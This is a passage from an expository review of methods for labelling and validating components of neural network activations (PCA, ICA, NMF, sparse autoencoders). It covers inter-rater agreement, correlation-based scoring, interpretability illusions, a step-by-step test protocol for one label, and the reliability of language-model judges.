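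The comparison between halves avoids this problem because no judge is in both. With four labels, the halves would agree by chance at least 25 per cent of the time, and more often if some labels are more common. Their average agreement of 55 per cent therefore gives a kappa of at most 0.40. This figure probably understates how stable the final labels are, since each half had only about three judges and a full group's choice varies less.

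The sample may also have raised overall agreement. A dimension that recurs in a hundred models would fall into one cluster and be labelled about once, while a hundred unrelated dimensions would each get their own cluster. The sample therefore probably has a larger share of rarely recurring dimensions than the full set, and most of those are labelled "neither", the label with the highest agreement.

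But the disagreements were not random. Judges who rejected "both" split almost evenly between its two parts, and only about 14 per cent of them saw no pattern. Two people who would both have written "green plants" could easily have chosen different categories, one "semantic" and the other "both", so the categories may understate here how similarly the judges saw the pictures.

The confusion between "visual" and "neither" is more serious, because it concerns whether there is any pattern. It also affects the kind of attribute Dey and colleagues were looking for, since edge angle and colour contrast are visual properties. Judges may find these properties harder to recognise in a grid of 64 different objects than in a row of patches that changes step by step.

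The ratings are reliable enough for the study's main comparison, because random labelling errors would shrink the gap between 78 and 4 per cent rather than create it. Mahner and colleagues also repeated the experiment at three earlier depths in the networks, with 2,098 more dimensions. At every depth, the share of judges who saw any pattern rose with universality, with rank correlations from 0.46 to 0.55. But a label from six people is weak evidence of what one particular dimension shows.

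Agreement also does not guarantee that a dimension is a stable part of the model. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, warn that symmetric NMF with more dimensions than the data support can fit noise with the extra ones, which may still look meaningful. The study of 162 models used 50 dimensions for every model in its main comparisons, though its authors found that the main results did not depend on that number.

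### Two experts instead of a crowd

An earlier study from the same research group, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024), found much higher agreement. It compared dimensions derived from human similarity judgements with dimensions from VGG-16 and four other networks. Two experts classified each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, and agreed 82 per cent of the time. They agreed 90 per cent of the time on whether a dimension reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing they could interpret. A third expert settled the disagreements.

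The experts probably did not reach 82 per cent agreement by often answering "unclear", since the final ratings put only 9 per cent of VGG-16's dimensions and 7 per cent of the human ones in that category. The 90 per cent agreement is harder to interpret because the experts would often have agreed by chance if they considered most dimensions to be single concepts, and the study gives no chance-corrected figure. The experts did not know which dimensions came from people and which from networks, but they worked in the same laboratory and may have shared habits for separating "visual" from "mixed" dimensions that people outside it might not follow.

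Twelve people from the laboratory also gave each of the network's dimensions up to five names. They saw photographs from five levels of the dimension, starting with the highest loadings, so the display was closer to a row along an axis than to a set of top examples alone. The study shows these names in word clouds, with more frequent names larger, but reports no measure of agreement on them.

### Spotting the odd video and naming the pattern

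Dima, Hebart and Isik (2023), in *A data-driven investigation of human action representations*, gave the same people an odd-one-out test and a naming task. The dimensions came from human judgements, not from a neural network. Participants had arranged short videos of everyday actions on a screen, with similar ones close together, and the researchers applied a sparse form of NMF to the resulting similarities. They found nine or ten dimensions in each of two sets, one of 152 videos and one of 65.

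New participants, 51 for each set, then tested the dimensions. In each trial, they saw seven videos that scored high on a dimension and one that scored low, and had to pick the odd one out. Afterwards they looked at the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring videos and wrote up to three labels.

| Set | Odd-one-out accuracy (chance 12.5%) | Share agreeing on the top label |
|---|---|---|
| 152 videos | 80% | 50% |
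| 65 videos | 61% | 34% |

Participants found the odd video more often than chance for every dimension, but on average no more than half of them agreed on a dimension's most common label. The two columns measure different things and have different chance levels, so the size of the gap between them can't be interpreted precisely. Still, the results show that people can reliably separate the high end of a dimension from the low end without agreeing on a name for the difference. Coherence scores such as those for AlexNet's principal components may therefore overstate how well judges would agree on names.

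The agreement figures also depend on how Dima and colleagues decided that two labels matched. They converted each label into a vector with FastText, a language tool, and counted two labels as related if the distance between their vectors was among the smallest 10 per cent. Synonyms could therefore count as matches, but a stricter or looser cut-off would change the figures. They used the proportion of related labels across different dimensions as the chance level, and most dimensions had consistent labels by this standard.

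When someone described a dimension by a pair of opposites, such as "nature vs home", Dima and colleagues kept only the first word. That is reasonable for NMF, whose dimensions run from the absence of a property to its presence. For a principal component, it would discard half the label, so two judges who named opposite ends of the same contrast would appear to disagree.

### Agreement on components of activations

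Few studies have measured whether people agree on names for components of a network's activations. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment close to the one needed to test Dey and colleagues' labels. They reduced the activations of image classifiers with PCA, NMF and k-means, and showed participants photographs with the relevant regions highlighted. Participants first chose which of five components matched a highlighted region in a new image, then described each component in one or two words. The researchers measured interpretability by how consistent these descriptions were from one person to another.

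Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF components are easier to interpret than those from PCA or k-means. However, they fitted the components separately to the images of each class. If every picture shows a dog, the plausible names are mostly parts of a dog, so people are more likely to agree on a name than they would be for a component fitted to a million assorted photographs. They also showed only photographs with high scores, which leaves out the negative end of a principal component.

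*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) also used free naming. Participants found the odd image among five 88 per cent of the time, and the paper reports that all of them labelled every concept accurately after seeing three images. Someone has to choose the right name beforehand to score accuracy, so this result measures agreement with the researchers as well as among participants. The study also asked people whether they accepted one another's labels, which is easier than independently producing a matching label.

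## Whether an agreed label is correct

If every judge labels a curve detector "clock", asking more people won't correct the mistake. A label is correct to the degree that it predicts the axis's values on stimuli the judges did not see.

Four premises connect an agreed label to an understanding of the network:

1. The images that the judges see represent the axis.
2. The pattern they notice drives the axis and does not merely accompany whatever does.
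3. The pattern holds over the axis's whole range and on new data.
4. The network uses the axis.

Optimised images can mislead, but running each one back through the network at least shows whether its score is close to the target. The other premises take more work to check.

### Dimensions that looked interpretable

Mahner and colleagues (2025) compared VGG-16 with people, and their results show how a label can pass several tests and still miss part of what a dimension represents. For people, they used 4.7 million choices in which a participant saw three objects and picked the odd one out. For VGG-16, they simulated 20 million choices by pairing the two images with the most similar activations and calling the third the odd one out. They then summarised each set with non-negative dimensions, 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16.

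Many of the network's dimensions looked much like human ones, and three tests seemed to confirm their labels. Heat maps showed that the image regions with the most influence on a dimension fitted its label. When an image generator produced pictures with high values on a dimension, they fitted its label too. Editing the colour, shape or background of a picture mostly changed its values on the dimensions as expected.

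When Mahner and colleagues compared a network directly with people, the results gave less reason to trust the labels. A network dimension that seemed to represent animals had high values for cages and mesh, and low values for some animals. One possible explanation is that photographs of caged animals led the network to associate animals with cages.

Heat maps and generated pictures are unlikely to expose this kind of error. A heat map explains the value of one image, and a generated picture shows one way of getting a high value. Neither involves a search for animals that score low or for other things that score high. The evidence against the label "animal" is that it predicts the wrong values for cages and for some animals. The human dimension is not the standard for judging the label, since a network need not group objects as people do.

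### Stimuli that separate shape from category

Two attributes may occur together so often that people cannot tell from photographs which one a component follows. In 2020 Bao and colleagues applied PCA to the first fully connected layer of AlexNet. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* describes the two leading components as "roughly corresponding" to stubby versus spiky shapes and animate versus inanimate things. Animals also differ from manufactured objects in outline and texture, so a component could separate the two groups without following animacy itself.

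Suppose that a component has these average scores for four kinds of image:

| | Stubby | Spiky |
|---|---|---|
| Animate | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Inanimate | 1.2 | −0.2 |

Changing an inanimate thing to an animate one of the same shape raises the score by 0.8, and changing a spiky shape to a stubby one raises it by 1.4. If 80 per cent of the animate things in a collection are stubby and 80 per cent of the inanimate things are spiky, the animate things score 1.64 higher on average, and more than half of that gap comes from shape. A judge would see animals at one end of the row and objects at the other, and would probably label the dimension "animate".

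Several experiments have separated shape from category, but in brains rather than artificial networks. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* describes a set of 54 images, for studying the human visual cortex, in which each of six categories, such as animals, tools and musical instruments, contains the same nine shapes. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* also controlled shape across types of object. Only one of the brain areas selective for tools responded more strongly on average to elongated things than to compact ones. Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) had already studied monkeys in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure*. They reported that similarity of shape explained the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object vision, better than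 shared meaning did.

Other studies used the AlexNet components as a coordinate system for the brain. Bao and colleagues had linked each quarter of the plane to a different network of regions in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* located these networks in two more monkeys. The two animate networks overlapped with areas that the study's own map marked as responding to animacy, but the four networks did not explain the gaps between those areas. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* plotted the preferences of tree shrew neurons on the same plane.

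These results support the components as a useful description of the brain, but they don't test the labels of the AlexNet components. A brain area could respond to animals of any shape while the component followed shape, or the reverse. A researcher could test the network more easily than a brain, by running the 54 images through AlexNet and computing each image's score on the component. Because every category appears once with every shape, the variance in the scores can be split into separate parts due to category and shape, plus a remainder. But only nine of the images show animals, so a test of animacy would need a larger set.

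### Checking a label over the whole range

Judges often see only the extremes of an axis. Suppose that 95 per cent of the photographs in the top tenth of an axis's scores show something animate, 5 per cent in the bottom tenth do, and half in each tenth between do. Judges who saw only the top and bottom tenths would write "animate against inanimate", and that label would fit 95 per cent of the photographs they saw. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the label correlates with them at only 0.32 across all the photographs, and so accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in scores.

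Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, proposed scoring labels by this correlation instead of by how well they fit the strongest examples. They published a revised version of the study as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*. For N photographs, the score is

ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ āᵢc̄ᵢ

where aᵢ is the unit's activation for photograph i, and cᵢ is 1 if the labelled concept is present and 0 if not. The bars mean that each list of numbers has been shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The network supplies the activations at almost no cost, but people have to supply the concept labels. Having three people check 50,000 photographs for a single concept would cost about $600.

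A small random sample takes less work but usually contains no example of a rare concept. In the ImageNet validation set, each class has 50 of the 50,000 photographs. A random sample of 180 has an 84 per cent chance of containing no photograph from a given class, which would make the correlation impossible to estimate.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws the most informative photographs more often and then corrects for having done so. The photographs that matter most are those with a large product āc̄, whether positive or negative. Since c is unknown before anyone has looked, they estimated it with SigLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image. The probability of drawing photograph x is

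q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2/N

where q_SigLIP is proportional to the size of the estimated product. Each sampled photograph then counts with weight 1/(N·q(x)), so one that is ten times as likely to appear as in a random sample counts a tenth as much. The 0.2/N term gives every photograph some chance of selection and keeps any weight from exceeding 5. Poor guesses by SigLIP make the estimate less precise but do not push it consistently up or down. The method needed about 13 times fewer photographs than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

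### Errors by the people who check

The people who check photographs also make mistakes. In a trial on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, Oikarinen and colleagues compared people's answers with the known ImageNet labels for ten units and estimated an error rate of about 23 per cent. In the 2025 version of their paper, they had estimated 13 per cent from five units.

Labelling errors distort the measured correlation most when a concept is rare. Suppose one person checks all 50,000 photographs for a concept that appears in 50, and errs at random 23 per cent of the time. They would mark 38 or 39 of the 50, along with about 11,500 photographs without the concept. Even if a unit followed the concept perfectly, the measured correlation would be 0.04. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, since people rarely confuse very different things, but the example shows how noise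 can make a correct label look worthless.

Several people can rate each photograph, but a majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule instead. If k of m people say that the concept is present, each errs with probability η, and the probability before any rating is π, then

P(present | ratings) = πL₁ / (πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀)

L₁ = (1 − η)ᵏ ηᵐ⁻ᵏ

L₀ = ηᵏ (1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

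With a rater error rate (η) of 0.23 and a prior probability of "yes" (π) of 0.05, two "yes" answers out of three give only a 15 per cent probability that "yes" is correct, and three out of three give 66 per cent. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain. If SigLIP puts the probability at 50 per cent before any ratings, two "yes" answers out of three raise it to 77 per cent. Pooling ratings this way needed about a third as many per photograph. Together, the two techniques cut the cost about fortyfold.

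The main study tested 100 units in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Five automatic methods had each labelled every unit, giving 1,000 labels. Three people checked 180 photographs for each label, at a total cost of $2,160. The best method's labels had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the units' activations, which corresponds to roughly 4 per cent of the variance.

That method was Linear Explanations, from an earlier paper by two of the same researchers. It was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues think methods based on language models did worse partly because they focused on the strongest examples and produced labels that were too specific.

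The method's winning score may be partly due to SigLIP, which both chose its labels and supplied the starting probabilities used to judge them. In the 2025 version, giving every photograph the same starting probability lowered the method's average score from 0.24 to 0.15 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.21 to 0.18 in ResNet-50, though it still came first in both.

The low correlations do not mean that all the labels were wrong. Rating errors reduce the correlation, and a single concept cannot describe a unit that responds to several things. In an automated test on ResNet-50, describing each unit with a weighted combination of about four concepts instead of one raised the average for one version of Linear Explanations from 0.18 to 0.29. The study tested single units, so it is unclear how well labels for principal components would do.

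### Scores that barely react to wrong labels

Whether a label seems correct depends on how it is scored as well as on the pictures used. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a unit that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, "animal" scores as well as "pet". If it is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit, "dog" scores as well as "pet".

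The first score is called recall and the second precision. *Network Dissection* uses intersection over union, which is the overlap divided by everything in either set. That score is highest for "pet" alone.

To test scores more generally, they damaged good labels in two ways, each of which should make a sound score fall. One test removed the concept from a random half of the inputs that had it, which imitates a label that is too specific. The other added the concept to random inputs until it was twice as common, which imitates a label that is too general.

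Suppose that a unit is active for exactly 50 of 50,000 photographs and silent for the rest. The scores for a perfect label and the two damaged ones would be:

| Score | Perfect label | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

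Accuracy hardly changes because almost all the photographs lack the concept and do not activate the unit, so even a badly damaged label is correct for them. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in real image and language networks. Accuracy fell noticeably for only 24 per cent of units when they removed half the labels, and recall did not fall for any unit when they doubled the labels.

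Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. In a further test on units whose meaning was known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, correlation was the best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones.

Correlation loses this advantage if the sample is badly chosen. A common shortcut is to take half the inputs from the strongest activations and half at random, without correcting for the resulting bias. With that sample, correlation fell for only 60 per cent of units when the labels doubled. Importance sampling also favours informative inputs, but corrects the bias by weighting them.

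Asking people whether a label fits the strongest photographs measures only recall, so it favours labels that are too general. Generating images from the label favours labels that are too narrow, because the images cannot show what else activates the unit. Ferrando and colleagues scored their explanations with generated images, so their scores for narrow explanations may be too high.

A good score must pass both tests, but a score that passes them can still rate a wrong label highly if the label names an attribute that tends to occur with the right one. In the example with stubby animals, "animate" would correlate well with the component on ordinary photographs, and only images that separated the two attributes would reveal the error.

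### One direction, several datasets

A label can also fit one collection of inputs over a unit's whole range of values and fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to those that began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, it responded most strongly to those in which people took objects out of pockets and bags.

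Pairs of annotators then looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that activated some direction most strongly or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for single units, 27 of 33 sets for random directions and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, units had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

The result for random directions is more troubling for labelled axes, because randomly chosen directions looked as meaningful as individual units. If two people agree that a pattern exists, that is therefore only weak evidence that the direction is special. This strengthens the case for adding random axes to Dey and colleagues' 2020 test.

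Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The datasets occupy different regions of the activation space, so the sentences that score highest along the same direction are of different kinds in each dataset. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the top few are often neighbours and share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

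Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each band. Within a single dataset, the word's count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23 to 30 per cent of unit–word pairs. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but about one pair in 13 million would do so by chance.

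The annotators saw only the ten strongest sentences, so a row that covers the whole range might have misled them less. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for the same illusion in images. Dey and colleagues chose their axes from ImageNet photographs alone, so their labels could have the same weakness.

### Whether the network uses the axis

A label may predict an axis's values on every input and still explain little about the network's behaviour if later layers don't use the axis. The removal experiments on AlexNet suggest that the network uses its leading components, but not that it uses the labelled attributes. If a component varies with both shape and animacy, removing it removes information about both, so the result doesn't show which one the network uses.

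Variance is also an unreliable guide to what a network uses. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned to report an easy feature and a hard one. With only the first two principal components, it still reported the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to report the hard one better than chance. Someone who labelled only the first two components would have missed the hard feature.

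The directions that a network needs can also change with the data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The researchers simplified the vectors that determine the model's attention by projecting them onto a few leading directions, which they found with singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA.

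With only four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The leading directions seemed to capture coarse properties, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lose finer detail that the new arrangements required. A label such as "odd or even depth" could be correct and still fail to explain how the model handles new arrangements.

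Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the original models less well on other programming languages than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat an earlier word. On such words, simplifying one component reduced agreement with the original to 75 per cent for Java and to as little as 61 per cent for other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so unfamiliar data do not always produce one. The models were small, and each test simplified only one component.

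### Testing one label

The following protocol tests the label "animate against inanimate" for a principal component of an image classifier. The pass marks are judgement calls, so the researcher should set them before collecting data.

1. **Write down the prediction.** Animate things should score higher than inanimate ones. List rival labels too, such as "stubby against spiky", and require a correlation of at least 0.5.
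2. **Check the pictures.** Run every image that the judges saw back through the network. If more than a fifth of the scores are over half a standard deviation from their targets, make a new row and collect new labels.
3. **Sample the whole range.** Score 50,000 photographs that played no part in finding or labelling the component. Sort them by score, divide them into tenths and draw 20 at random from each. EleutherAI, a research group, similarly tests labels for language-model features on examples from every tenth of the activation range, together with random inputs that do not activate the feature. Equal numbers from equal tenths need no weights, but a rare attribute would require importance sampling.
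4. **Collect blind ratings.** Ask three people who cannot see the scores whether each of the 200 photographs shows something animate. At 0.4 cents per rating, this costs $2.40. Pool the answers with Bayes' rule.
5. **Compute the correlation.** With 200 photographs, a result of 0.60 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.68. Check that the share of animate things rises through the middle tenths as well as at the ends. Then test labels taken from 19 other components on the same photographs. As in the control proposed for ICA, the label should beat all 19. The ratings for all 20 labels would cost $48.
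6. **Change the dataset.** Repeat the test on 200 photographs from a different collection without refitting the component. A fall from 0.60 to 0.20, with an interval of about 0.06 to 0.33, would mean that the label depends heavily on the first collection.
7. **Separate the rivals.** Collect 40 images each of stubby animate, spiky animate, stubby inanimate and spiky inanimate things. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, this measures the effect of animacy to within about 0.3, and the effect of shape equally well.
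8. **Test the network's use of the axis.** Raise each photograph's score on the component by one standard deviation, leave its other scores unchanged and run the remaining layers. The probabilities of animal classes should rise. Repeat this with shifts of the same length along 19 random directions, and see whether the component has the largest effect.

Suppose the correlation is 0.60 on the first collection and 0.55 on the second, and that shifting the component raises the animal classes more than any random direction does. The label "animate" has then passed every test except the one that separates animacy from shape. If the averages in that test match the earlier table, shape changes the score by 1.4 and animacy by 0.8. A better label would then be "stubby against spiky, and to a lesser extent animate against inanimate", even if every judge had written "animate".

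## Components of language models, and language models as judges

For an image network, a program can visualise a point on an axis by adjusting an image in small steps. This is harder with text, which consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) with nothing in between. Language model researchers therefore usually rank existing passages. They run a large collection of text through the model, record the activation vector at each token and show a judge the passages with the highest values on an axis.

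The main weakness of ranked passages, as of ranked photographs, is that nothing holds the other attributes fixed. Text adds another problem because these models process it from left to right. The activation vector at a token reflects only that token and the ones before it, whereas a judge reads the whole passage. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about two banks, the first with accounts and vaults and the second made of earth beside a river. When GPT-2 Small reaches the second "bank", components for finance are still active, because the word "earth" comes later. A judge who knew how the sentence ended might wrongly reject the label "finance".

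There are also far too many axes for people to label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) decomposed the activations at one layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million axes. About 65 per cent never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. At Dey and colleagues' rate of two minutes per axis, labelling the rest would take one person nearly 200 working years. Researchers therefore often have language models write and score the labels.

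### Sparse autoencoders

Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which is now a more common way to decompose a language model's activations than PCA, ICA or NMF. It computes a score fᵢ for each feature, sets negative scores to zero, and rebuilds the activation vector x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

where b is a constant vector and each d is the direction of one feature. If the directions have length 1, training minimises the average of

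‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises high scores, which pushes most of them to zero. F can be much larger than the number of units. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders with between 1 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance.

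With more directions than units, many sums of directions can give the same vector, and training favours the sum with the lowest penalty. In the earlier example of two units representing three colours, dark red and salmon share the point (1/3, 0). A sparse autoencoder with one direction per colour could rebuild that point from one third of red, at a penalty of λ/3, or from full red and two thirds each of green and blue, at a penalty of 7λ/3. The first penalty is lower, so the autoencoder would represent salmon as dark red. The method therefore relies on inputs in which few features occur together.

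The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend heavily on how researchers train it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), the results vary with the starting values and the strength of the penalty, and 10 to 50 per cent of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder may never activate. Two runs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half their features, and rare features vary most. A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that fit its label. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word has absorbed part of its direction.

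### ICA on a language model

Liu and Han returned to ICA partly because sparse autoencoders take so much computing power to train. They report that Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. They fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activation vectors per layer.

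FastICA copes badly with such data. A few tokens have extremely long activation vectors, and a few components keep turning long after the rest have settled. Liu and Han made three changes:

1. They divided each activation vector by its length, so that a few tokens could not dominate the fit.
2. If some components had not settled within the allowed number of iterations, they accepted the layer as long as about 95 per cent had, and marked the others as unstable.
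3. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

In GPT-2 Small, unmodified FastICA succeeded in only 2 of 12 layers. The first two changes raised this to 10 and reduced total iterations by 21.5 per cent. But dividing by length discards the overall strength of the activations, so an axis that followed only strength would disappear, as contrast did under cosine similarity. A component that converges in one run may also differ in a run on other text.

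To test whether people could label the components, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from those that had settled in each model. For each component, expert annotators labelled only the end with the strongest response. They started with the highest-scoring passages and, if the pattern was unclear, also looked at passages with middling, near-zero and opposite scores. They then wrote new sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not, and revised the label until it predicted the results.

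For a component labelled "gaming language", the annotators wrote a sentence that begins "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up", which scored 21.5. A matching sentence that begins "Don't leave before dinner unless everyone has arrived" scored 0.2. Pairs like this keep one attribute, here the sentence structure, while changing another. Images of stubby and spiky animals would do the same for AlexNet.

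The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new pairs of sentences, and judged 121 supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. This is better evidence than agreement about the top passages, because the test checked whether the labels predicted scores on new text. But the audit was not blind, because the second expert saw each label before testing it, wrote the test sentences and graded the results.

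The grades were also generous. The auditor gave one component's label, "Scientific research, Citation", 9 out of 10 but changed it to "scientific reference-title final period". The original label implies that the component is active throughout a scientific article, whereas the revised one implies that it is active only at a full stop in the reference list.

The annotators labelled only ICA components, so the result of 127 out of 150 has no baseline. In BERT, random directions looked as meaningful as single units to people who saw only the top sentences. Random directions might do worse when tested with matched sentences, but someone would have to label them under the same protocol to find out.

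Liu and Han also compared ICA with public sparse autoencoders on two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks. One test trains a simple classifier on only the few axes that best separate texts about a topic from other texts. ICA was competitive with the sparse autoencoders and consistently better than PCA. ICA and PCA can both return a full set of axes for the same space, so this result favours choosing axes by how non-Gaussian their scores are rather than by variance.

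The other test removes the axes most associated with a topic and checks whether this harms a classifier for that topic more than classifiers for other topics. ICA did better when a small or moderate number of axes were removed, but sparse autoencoders matched or overtook it when many were. An ICA basis has far fewer axes than a sparse autoencoder, so removing the same number may change the activations more. That can't explain the whole advantage, because the score subtracts the damage to other topics. But Liu and Han caution that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings.

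ICA and sparse autoencoders find partly different axes. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the closest sparse autoencoder direction. Most components had a moderately similar match, but some had almost none. When the match was close, the component and the direction usually responded to the same passages.

### Factorising MLP activations

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) instead uses an adapted form of NMF to study the hidden units of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each layer. Arora and colleagues found small circuits in the same kind of units.

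Ordinary NMF cannot reproduce negative activations, which are common in these units. Semi-non-negative factorisation therefore approximates the activations as

A ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0

where A has one row per unit and one column per token. Each column of Z is a feature's direction, whose entries may have either sign, and Y holds the features' scores. A feature can therefore lower some units while raising others, but the model can never subtract a whole feature. Shafran and colleagues also kept only the largest entries in each direction and set the rest to zero, so that each feature involved a limited group of units.

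Allowing negative entries lets more solutions fit the data. In the two-unit example with hidden sources, ordinary NMF had to place one component at 0 degrees, which identified source 1. If negative entries are allowed, both components can move outwards and still fit the data perfectly, so the factorisation alone no longer identifies either source. Restricting the number of non-zero entries may narrow the range of solutions.

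To test whether features matched their labels, Shafran and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini describe the passages that scored highest for each feature. They then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For more than three quarters of the features, the fitting sentences produced activations closer to the feature's direction than the neutral ones did. This is a weak test, because a meaningless label might pass half the time. By this measure, the features did about as well as those from large public sparse autoencoders and better than those from autoencoders of the same size trained on the same data.

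The steering results were stronger. Shafran and colleagues amplified one feature at a time while Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini scored how well the text expressed the labelled concept and how fluent it was. The features outperformed those from sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. They often matched or beat directions computed from sentences already sorted by concept, even though that method is given the concept in advance. However, each feature was scored at its best result across seven strengths and both signs, so a label could score well even if the concept appeared only when the feature was reversed.

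Shafran and colleagues found a group of units that the features for all seven days of the week shared, and other units that only one day's feature used. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared group made all seven day names more likely. Amplifying the units specific to Sunday made "Sunday" more likely and the other six less likely. The labels "day of the week" and "Sunday" therefore predicted both what would activate the units and how amplifying them would change the model's output.

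### Whether the older methods are enough

The argument for returning to ICA and NMF is that a small set of axes takes little compute to find and is often good enough to show what a layer contains. Liu and Han add that earlier studies underestimated ICA because they used software unsuited to language models. Shafran and colleagues tested steering with semi-non-negative factorisation but left out PCA and ICA, citing earlier poor results that included one of the studies Liu and Han criticise. It is therefore unknown whether ICA or semi-non-negative factorisation steers better.

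The main reply is that standard ICA cannot return more components than a layer has units, so some features must remain mixed if the layer relies heavily on superposition. Barez and colleagues also doubt that a network's features are independent, and note that NMF needs a lot of computation when there are many components. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features at a time. Liu and Han accept the limit on ICA and recommend it as a first look at a layer, after which researchers can decide where a sparse autoencoder is worth training. Their results support this more modest claim.

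Sparse autoencoders did better than PCA in a test on another task. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, studied models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts, and tried to predict which experts a token would reach. They measured accuracy with F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sparse autoencoder features scored 0.73, single units 0.59 and principal components 0.54. For the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B, the scores were 0.74, 0.67 and 0.68, in the same order. Each prediction could use only the 32 or 128 strongest values for a token, which suits sparse autoencoders because they are trained to concentrate information in a few values. The comparison did not include ICA.

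### How far to trust a machine judge

Shafran and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human ratings on 50 examples, because their steering results depend on those scores. The rank correlation was 0.8. With so few examples, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.65 to 0.9. This rules out random scoring and makes a large average difference between methods believable.

The check on 50 examples is not enough to support the score of any one feature, or to show that the judge treats all four methods alike, because dividing the examples evenly would leave about 12 for each method. A correlation also does not detect constant errors, so a judge that always gave one point too many could still have a correlation of 1. The check covered only GPT-4o-mini's scoring of generated text. The model had also written the labels, and nobody compared those with labels written by people.

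Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, evaluated features without written labels. They argue that a bad label can make a clear feature look meaningless, and that people may understand a feature without being able to put it into words. Their judges saw five short passages and had to pick the odd one out. Four of the passages activated a feature to a similar degree, and one did not activate it. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M.

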